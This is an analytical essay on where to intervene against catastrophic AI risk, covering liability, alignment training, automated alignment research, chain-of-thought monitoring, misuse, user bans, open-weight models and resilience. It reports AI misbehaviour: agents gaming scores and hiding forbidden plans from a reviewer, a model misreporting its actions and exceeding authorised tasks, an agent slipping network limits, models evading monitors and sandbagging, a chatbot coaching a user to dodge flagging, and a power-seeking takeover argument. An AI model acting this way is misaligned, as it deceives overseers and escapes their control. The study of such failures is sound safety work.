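The principle of holding the least-cost avoider responsible can be hard to apply. In an example from Curl and Rozenshtein, an AI system gives a user plausible but false medical information, and the user relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medicine. The company offering the application could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled or filtered it, and the user could have checked it with another source. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions would have been cheapest or worked best.

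Places to intervene are hard to compare partly because the effort a measure requires of one person is a poor guide to the total effort. Checking an answer might take a user only a minute, but a million such checks take almost 17,000 hours. A developer might improve the model's answers in far less time. But the users' checks would also catch errors that the developer had missed, so the two measures do not provide quite the same protection.

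Curl and Rozenshtein still find the principle useful as a starting point. When a system fails unpredictably, they would look first to the developer and the company that deployed it. When someone deliberately misuses a system, the principle may point to the user, who chose to do harm. This second suggestion is weak for catastrophes, because an attacker who expects to die or escape will not respond to a threat of punishment, and no individual could compensate the victims. The attacker could easily avoid the harm by choosing not to attack, but that does not give anyone else an easy way to influence that choice.

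The principle is also hard to reconcile with defence in depth. It assigns responsibility to one party, but protecting against a catastrophe may require several parties to act, in case the best-placed one fails. If the law made only the developer responsible, a company deploying the model might see less reason to pay for its own monitoring. Curl and Rozenshtein allow for sharing responsibility across the whole chain of production when a harm is unacceptable in any context, and liability law offers several ways to do this.

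### Meadows's ranking of leverage points

Some authors think certain kinds of change are more powerful than others in almost any system. The systems analyst Donella Meadows described leverage points as places in a company, an economy or an ecosystem where a small shift can have very large effects. She ranked twelve of them, and *Drivers of sustainability transformations* lists them in order. Numbers such as taxes, subsidies and standards rank lowest. Physical structures, delays and feedback loops come higher, followed by the flow of information and the rules of the system. The system's goals and the mindset behind them are near the top. The ability to recognise that every such mindset is limited ranks highest.

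Applied to AI, the ranking would put the size of a fine near the bottom, a duty to report incidents in the middle because it changes who has information, and a change in companies' goals near the top. This seems to favour work on shareholders and competition over work on individual AI systems.

But Meadows's leverage differs from the fall in risk per unit of effort. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on sustainable development, describes shallow leverage points as fairly easy to act on but weak in effect, and deep ones as potentially transformative but harder to alter. A deep change can therefore be a poor use of effort. For example, if a campaign to change the AI industry's goals would remove 2 points of risk but has a 1% chance of success, its expected benefit is 0.02 points. A technical standard that would remove only 0.1 points but has a 50%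 chance of adoption has an expected benefit of 0.05 points.

The evidence for the ranking is also thin. The Systems Thinking Alliance, in *Transforming systems with leverage points insights and critiques and future directions*, reports that critics object to the ranking's lack of empirical support, its emphasis on abstract deep points and its deterministic view of systems. *Stop Using Leverage Points*, an essay by an admirer of Meadows's work, argues on more practical grounds that people treat the twelve points as places where they can force a system to do what they want. For example, a government that made companies change their stated goals could find that they had changed little besides their public documents.

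Meadows's list can still help people notice options they might have missed, such as changing who receives a warning instead of raising a penalty. It does not show that goals or mindsets are the best place to prevent an AI catastrophe. If they are, it is probably because they affect many steps on many pathways, and we can examine that claim for each pathway separately.

### Estimating the risks

How an organisation defines catastrophe can determine which place to intervene looks best. Anthropic's first safety framework, published in 2023, counted large-scale devastation as catastrophic only if an AI model "directly caused" it and it would not have occurred otherwise. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that this leaves out indirect causes, such as an AI arms race that makes war more likely. Under Anthropic's definition,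 preventing such an arms race would appear to have no benefit.

The framework also assessed models one at a time. Kasirzadeh argues that several models could each fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk but exceed it together. Anthropic illustrated this threshold with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not rigorously justify it. Kasirzadeh warns that a company could argue for a higher threshold to place its own system in a safer category and escape stricter rules.

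Better models of cause and effect might help. Kasirzadeh suggests building tools to simulate long causal chains, but acknowledges that predicting indirect effects over a long period is enormously difficult.

Comparing links requires less information than estimating the total risk. If the three pathways carried risks of 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1% instead of 3%, 2% and 1%, every reduction would be a tenth as large and the ranking would stay the same. The absolute figures matter for deciding how much to spend on preventing AI catastrophes. For choosing between links, it is often more useful to find the assumption that would reverse the ranking if it were wrong. In the earlier example, that assumption concerned whether displacement would undo more than a sixth of the benefit of slower releases. Evidence on this might come from how customers behaved when a company delayed a product.

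### Who is acting

A researcher, an employee, an investor and a legislator could agree on every probability and still be right to work on different links, because they can influence different things. Suppose a rule requiring companies to monitor their internal tests would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. A legislator on the right committee might raise the rule's chance of passing by 2 percentage points with a year's work, for an expected reduction in risk of 0.02 points. A researcher who spent the same year campaigning might raise it by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected reduction of 0.001 points. If that researcher could instead reduce the risk by 0.005 points by improving a monitor, they should do that, even though the legislator should still pursue the rule.

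An employee may have opportunities to intervene that last only a few hours. When OpenAI's on-call staff received the alert of 27 June, they could at least have pressed for the test to stop, while no legislator knew there was anything to stop. But an employee who halts a project or reports a concern may damage their career. An investor risks money and can put pressure on managers, but a small shareholder acting alone will rarely change their minds. A legislator can bind companies that don't want to be careful, though usually only those within the country's reach.

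Interventions at different places can also be complementary. A rule on monitoring achieves little unless researchers have built a monitor that works, and officials may never learn that a company has broken the rule unless an employee tells them. In the extreme case, each intervention achieves nothing alone, so anyone who assessed them separately would recommend none of them.

The number of people already working on a link matters too. Early work on a problem often finds the easiest improvements, so the next person may achieve less than the average person before them. If a hundred teams were testing models for dangerous knowledge of biology and only two were studying how groups of AI agents behave, a new team might do more good by studying groups of agents, even if biology were the larger risk.

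## Changing the AI system

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes it as the main contribution that leading AI companies make to safety. Developers can also limit what a system can do and build safeguards around it. They can start all of this without a new law or an agreement with rivals.

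### What developers can change

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), a position paper, groups ways to limit a model's abilities into three layers: the data it learns from, the training methods, and the safeguards around the finished system. The paper recommends combining the layers because each tends to fail in its own way.

The most direct way to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon is to keep it from learning how. Developers can filter the training data, but this can also remove useful knowledge, and a model may still piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless data. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* describes an alternative that the company is researching with Anthropic. Developers train a model so that dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, is stored in separate compartments that they can remove.

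Training can also change what a model aims at and what it refuses. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the original model until its answers score well. A variant uses ratings from an AI system instead of people. Companies usually want the result to be helpful, honest and harmless. These aims can conflict, and users exploit the conflict with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a refusal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the trained behaviour.

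Safeguards around the model include filters on requests and answers, limits on network access, and monitoring of agents' actions. They work only while the company runs the model itself, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. They also cost money, and OpenAI has accepted a 20% increase in computing for its new safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

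### The case for starting with the system

In a loss-of-control pathway, there may be no malicious user to stop, as there was none in the Hugging Face break-in. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that such a pathway could end in catastrophe if it involved AGI, which they define as a hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. Whatever its final goal, an AGI would usually be more likely to reach it if it gained power and resources and prevented anyone from changing its goals or destroying it. An AGI with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to take control from humans, and might be able to.

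One objection is that extreme power may be no more useful than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has drawbacks. The paper replies that these drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than its opponents, and that more resources always help with some goals, such as maximising pleasure. Another objection is that future systems may act on habits learned in training instead of pursuing a single goal. The paper replies that those habits could include seeking power, and that any system able to plan would notice that power is useful. It claims only that the argument is credible, and says that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

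If the argument is right, the best opportunity to prevent a sudden takeover comes before release. After release, society is assumed to be unable to restrain a powerful enough model that aims to disempower humanity. In a gradual loss of control, however, institutions would have many chances to stop handing decisions to AI.

Work on the system also scales well. A company can train a model once to report when a task is impossible, and the training carries over to ten thousand copies, whereas it would have to teach ten thousand employees to do the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour.

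If training leaves a weakness that nobody notices, every copy of the model has it, and the copies may all fail in the same situation. A company's correction also doesn't reach rivals' models or older versions that people have already downloaded. Even well-aligned systems might cause harm collectively.

### Automated research on known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence that training can correct particular faults. In the study, researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and UC Berkeley tested whether AI agents could do the work of alignment researchers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, tried to correct ten faults in small, publicly available models. The faults included deception, power seeking, agreeing with a user's mistakes, giving in to jailbreaks,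 and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received the model's scores on three to five tests. The agents could see one another's results. They could not train the model on a stronger model's answers, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

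The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. This kept them from neglecting the difficult tests.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's behaviour on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements persisted. The methods also helped in almost all simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the fault. But when agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

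For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for correcting seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably owed something to luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. If the results hold more widely, they would reduce the effort this kind of work takes, which is E in the formula for leverage.

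A smaller experiment came closer to how companies might use the method. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, using some 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten faults.

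Chen and colleagues caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed it. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

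A larger limitation is that the agents need a test to optimise. They cannot correct a fault that nobody has thought to test for, and some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. In 2026, OpenAI's staff began using a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in ways that the tests before its deployment had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access, but this approach works only for failures that a company can survive and study.

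Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about automating the whole field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks on which neither humans nor AI agents can reliably spot mistakes. Even if no agent sabotaged the work, systematic errors could accumulate until developers were confident in a misaligned system. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by choosing faults with established tests, so their results do not show that it can be overcome.

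### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with evidence that its alignment had improved. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards used in products, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time and Astra did so 0% of the time. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

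Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports the opposite result from an outside test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Both results can be correct, since the tests put the model in different situations. But they suggest that a perfect score on a test designed around the last incident is weak evidence that the model won't cause the next one.

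At the end of September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

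The model had also improved in that it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. When something blocks an agent, the agent needs to know whether to work around it or stop. Training that rewards finishing the task may teach it to work around every block, although OpenAI had yet to establish what caused the change.

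The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a release, and that a correction in one version may not carry over to the next, so developers have to keep testing for faults they thought they had fixed. The press accounts rely on a Wall Street Journal report and Jain's statements and give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or how close the decision was.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It was the company's first public model to be rated a "high" risk for its ability to speed up the development of new AI (ratings from InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters. Shelving one version therefore delayed the product line by only weeks.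 The release does not by itself show that OpenAI had fixed the fault.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Monitoring can catch misalignment that remains after training. But OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can spot misconduct in GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought (its written reasoning). The Stack quotes this passage in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

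When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. These findings are not evidence that Astra hides its intentions without being told to. OpenAI found no sign that the model was concealing messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

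AI models appear to be able to do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that in AISI's tests Astra solved mathematics problems this way, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour. It outperformed Sol by a factor of about ten. A monitor that reads written reasoning has nothing to read in such cases, though it can still check the model's actions.

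This makes the evidence of better alignment harder to interpret. If Astra behaves well in tests, it may be better aligned or better at recognising what a tester wants to see. Written reasoning used to help distinguish the two. A capable, misaligned model could also defeat the behavioural tests and the monitor for the same reason, so developers should not count them as fully independent safeguards. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

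Part of the problem may be how developers design models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers of a model repeatedly. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. A developer can choose a more readable design on its own, but may find it hard to stick with if less readable designs are cheaper to run.

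### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, object to concentrating on models at all. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts outside the model. For instance, the text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the attacker need not show to the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

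Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern general biology, and the hardest steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. They would therefore put most defences against misuse where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they do not call alignment useless. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking, and they make exceptions for outputs that are harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material.

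Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He rejects blanket statements that exclude either. His claim is modest, and Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of it by allowing exceptions. The remaining dispute is over how much a change to the model can achieve in a given case.

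Traditional safety engineering gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that the same humanoid robot needs different precautions in a care home, where it may touch frail people, and in a factory, where the main danger is to maintenance staff. Engineers who try to assess a component without knowing its use have to consider every possible use. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric car motor, and a general-purpose AI model has far more uses.

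A criminal might ask a model for code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's software, and the hospital's own security analyst might ask for the same code to find out whether the flaw is real. The model cannot reliably tell them apart, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The Next Web (2026) reports that the public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses to write such code for anyone, but that the company plans to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests. The decision about whom to trust is therefore made outside the model.

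A model that refuses everyone also refuses people with legitimate needs, as happened in July when commercial models would not help the defenders of Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor accept blanket refusals when little of value is lost, as when developers make their models refuse to produce any nude images. The same reasoning could justify refusing all help with making a pathogen more dangerous, since few people need it and the possible harm is enormous. Defences outside the model also have to be more reliable in this case, because an email scanner that misses one message in a hundred is still useful, but missing one engineered pandemic could cause mass death.

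An attacker could still ask only innocent-sounding questions, but that was a stronger objection when models mostly answered one question at a time. An agent that carries out a whole project has much more of the context, unless the attacker divides the work among several accounts or models.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 is an example of loss of control. An agent in training was supposed to work offline, but it got through a gap in the network restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. No attacker was hiding the context from the model. A lack of information also doesn't explain the attack by agents in July, because they described it as outside their task and carried on. Changing what the model tends to do looks much more promising here than in the hospital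 case.

But the agent's setting also mattered in September. Closing the network gap would have kept the agent offline, and a monitor outside the model caught it. O'Keefe's position fits this case better than a rule that favours one kind of measure over the other. But as systems become more capable, developers will find it harder to close every gap in advance, and safety will depend more on whether the system looks for one.

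### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse of AGI would be extremely hard without some alignment, because nobody could get an uncontrollable system to carry out a long plan. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to both a well-meaning chemist and a poisoner. The people who build the system could also misuse it, or a government could force them to.

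The invented figures from the previous section show when this would matter. Suppose the risk is 3% from misuse and 2% from a system escaping its operators, and a new training method halves the risk of escape. The total risk falls from 5% to 4%. If the method also raised the risk of misuse by a fifth, to 3.6%, the total would be 4.6%, still lower than before. If it raised the risk of misuse by more than a third, the total would rise above 5%, even though the risk of escape had halved.

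Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment does not have to increase misuse. The effect depends first on whose goals the system serves. A system aligned only with its owner may disregard everyone else, while one aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would have no reason to help one group dominate another. But someone with enough access could retrain the second kind of system to serve a narrower group.

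The effect also depends on whether the system's goals can change. Some methods would give a system fixed goals, which makes it harder for a bad user to redirect. But the system becomes misaligned if developers choose those goals badly or human wishes change. Other methods would keep updating the goals to match what people want. That lowers the risk of misalignment but makes the system a better tool for whoever controls it. Corrigibility, or accepting correction from people, raises the same problem because anyone who can correct a system can also repurpose it.

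Work on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, may largely avoid the conflict, because it can make jailbreaks less effective without giving anyone a new way to steer the system. The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that both risks can fall together, at least in current models. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than Sol and stays within its limits more reliably. These measurements are mostly OpenAI's own, and AISI's simulated attacks are a reason for caution about the claim that Astra stays within its limits more reliably.

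Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, since they examined only a few techniques and AGI does not exist. They still think it likely that some influential alignment methods raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many social measures, such as slowing a race between companies, are more likely to reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse, and they would give these measures more weight than narrow technical work. That preference needs further support, because a measure with no harmful side effect can still achieve very little. In the invented example, the training method that raised misuse by a fifth still removed 0.4 points of risk, while a social measure that cut both risks by 5% would remove only 0.25.

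## Acting on users and protecting those they could harm

Training changes a model's answers to everyone who uses it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also treat individual users differently, because every request comes through an account. When a dangerous user gets past these safeguards, hospitals, software makers and governments can still make an attack harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

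### What a company can do about a user

A company can check who applicants are before giving them accounts. It can limit its most dangerous tools to people with a good reason to use them, as OpenAI plans to do for vetted security teams, or give a new system to a small group first and widen access in stages. It can also scan users' requests for signs of misuse and have staff review what it finds. It can then suspend a user's account or report the user to the authorities.

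These measures depend on each other. Suspending a user achieves little if they can open a second account, so a suspension may need an identity check. A report helps the police only if it identifies someone they can find. Bernardi and colleagues classify staged release and the removal of customers as measures that affect diffusion, because they change who has a capability.

### The British Columbia shooting

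On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its monitoring system had flagged conversations that described violence, and staff discussed whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ARY News summarised in *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026).

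OpenAI decided not to report the user to police. Its threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI also said that unannounced police visits can distress people and that reporting users raises privacy concerns.

After the ban, she still had access to ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police named her (Castanet, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*). Mother Jones later reported that the chatbot had advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that the system would not flag her again, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If that report is right, the model helped a user evade the company's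 monitoring.

A referral might not have prevented the shooting. Police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, then later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*. A warning from OpenAI might have made officers look again, but nobody can know. Experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision not to alert police. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called it "a missed opportunity". Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned against making AI companies a private surveillance service for the police.

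A hypothetical example shows why any threshold is difficult to set. Suppose that 10 of a company's 10 million users are planning an attack. Its monitor catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 10,000 people. If the company reported everyone flagged, the police would have to investigate those 10,000 innocent people to find the 9 attackers. Human review can shorten the list, but each further cut risks removing an attacker.

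For a possible catastrophe, a company could reasonably accept many more false alarms, since one missed case could kill far more people. Requiring a threat to be imminent also makes less sense. A group trying to make a biological weapon might need a year of work, and by the time the danger was imminent, the group might no longer need the chatbot.

OpenAI has since promised to detect returning banned users better, strengthen its rules on contacting the police and set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It resists a general duty to report. In a lawsuit over the shooting, it argued that courts should not hold it to the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn of a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

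For most of 2026, outsiders had little chance to judge how well OpenAI had applied its threshold. The company refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It also went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 3 December a US judge ordered the release of the chat logs with limited redactions. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (CityNews, 2026) reports that the logs include advice on making weapons.

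### How much AI adds to a user's ability

Restricting a user's access to AI can prevent only the harm that AI would have made possible. If an attacker would succeed just as often with a search engine, closing their account does not reduce the harm.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use in gene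 therapy.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

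Nine successes are too few to give a clear answer. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing how few people had succeeded, they decided to pool the results of all five tasks. The pooled analysis suggests that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

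This gives a rough limit on what restricting novices could achieve. If AI multiplies the chance of success by u, taking AI away reduces that chance by

1 − 1/u

Taking AI away would reduce the chance of success by about 30% at the central estimate and 62% at the top of the interval, but would increase it at the bottom. These figures apply to single laboratory tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

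The result contrasts with models' scores on written tests of biological knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and later exceeded them by up to 60%. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone with scientific training might get much more out of the same system, but the trial did not test this.

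The trial is also old for this field. It ran from June to August 2025, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better interfaces and more practised users could all increase the effect. The result is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn novices into capable virologists in the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence that restricting biological help is unnecessary now.

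A hacker faces fewer physical obstacles, because an AI system can write and run an attack itself. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, describes a case from October 2026 involving the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish some security repairs before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

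### How long a restriction lasts

A dangerous user banned by one company can switch to another company's model. This is hardest to prevent with open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer has published these, nobody can monitor every user, ban an abuser or withdraw the model.

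A restriction can therefore hold only until open-weight models catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI put that lag at 6 to 7 months, using a different measure and a newer open-weight model.

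Suppose a company releases a model in January and lets only vetted users use it for hacking. On these estimates, someone it rejects could download a model of similar ability between May and August. This delay begins when the closed model comes out, so if the company takes three months to notice an abuser, much of the delay has already passed. Price would be little obstacle. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, compared with $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

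Open-weight models can be only months behind the leading closed models and still be much less capable if the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but also trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

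A restriction's value also depends on how capable a model the attack requires. Restricting a better model does not prevent an attack that an existing open-weight model is good enough to support. If the attack requires the best model available, the restriction delays it, and defenders with access to that model can use the time to find and fix weaknesses. The lag measured for hacking may not apply to biology, which AISI's estimate does not cover.

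### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Restrictions on users eventually lose their effect, so society also needs protection that works whichever model an attacker has. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation and divide it into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive to attempt, defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI for cyberattacks on essential services. They give no biological example, but the same division fits a group that uses AI to make and release a contagious pathogen.

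| | Cyberattack on essential services | Release of an engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements that make attackers easier to find and prosecute | Checks on customers who order synthetic DNA |
| Defence | AI tools that find and repair weak software | Filtered air in public buildings |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals and practised plans for restarting the grid | Early detection, isolation, treatment and new vaccines |

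Prosecution happens after an attack, but it counts as avoidance because the prospect of punishment discourages attackers. Where punishment would not deter an attacker, avoidance has to rely on denying access to materials. Screening DNA orders does this whether the buyer got instructions from ChatGPT, an open-weight model or a textbook, though a buyer could evade it by finding a supplier that does not screen orders.

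Whether a measure counts as a defence or a remedy depends on which event we treat as the initial harm. Isolating patients is a remedy if that event is the first infection, but a defence if it is a pandemic. Whichever label we choose, going through the steps in order can reveal a gap. A country may have good hospitals, for example, but no way to notice an outbreak before they fill up.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting, which requires it to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Societies have less time to adapt to AI, and its part in a harm may be harder to trace.

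### The case for relying on resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) would make resilience the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt a technology and reorganise their work around it. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Such policies become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and if everyone relies on a handful of models, one flaw or leak can affect everyone.

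Open-weight models lag only briefly behind the leading closed models, which supports the first of these objections. Resilience also has benefits unrelated to AI, such as backup power that helps a hospital during a storm and filtered air that reduces the spread of influenza, so only part of its expense should count as AI safety spending when calculating leverage. A hospital is rarely the least-cost avoider of an attack, but it may be the only party still able to act after a model has spread.

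Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated. He argues that hospitals can't change their methods within a week, unlike ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files until they pay.

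The Firefox case supports Papadatos's argument. Publishing a repair is normally part of defence, but it also reveals the weakness to attackers, and AI can now exploit it before users receive the update. Browser makers could shorten that delay, but a hospital with old equipment may have no update to install.

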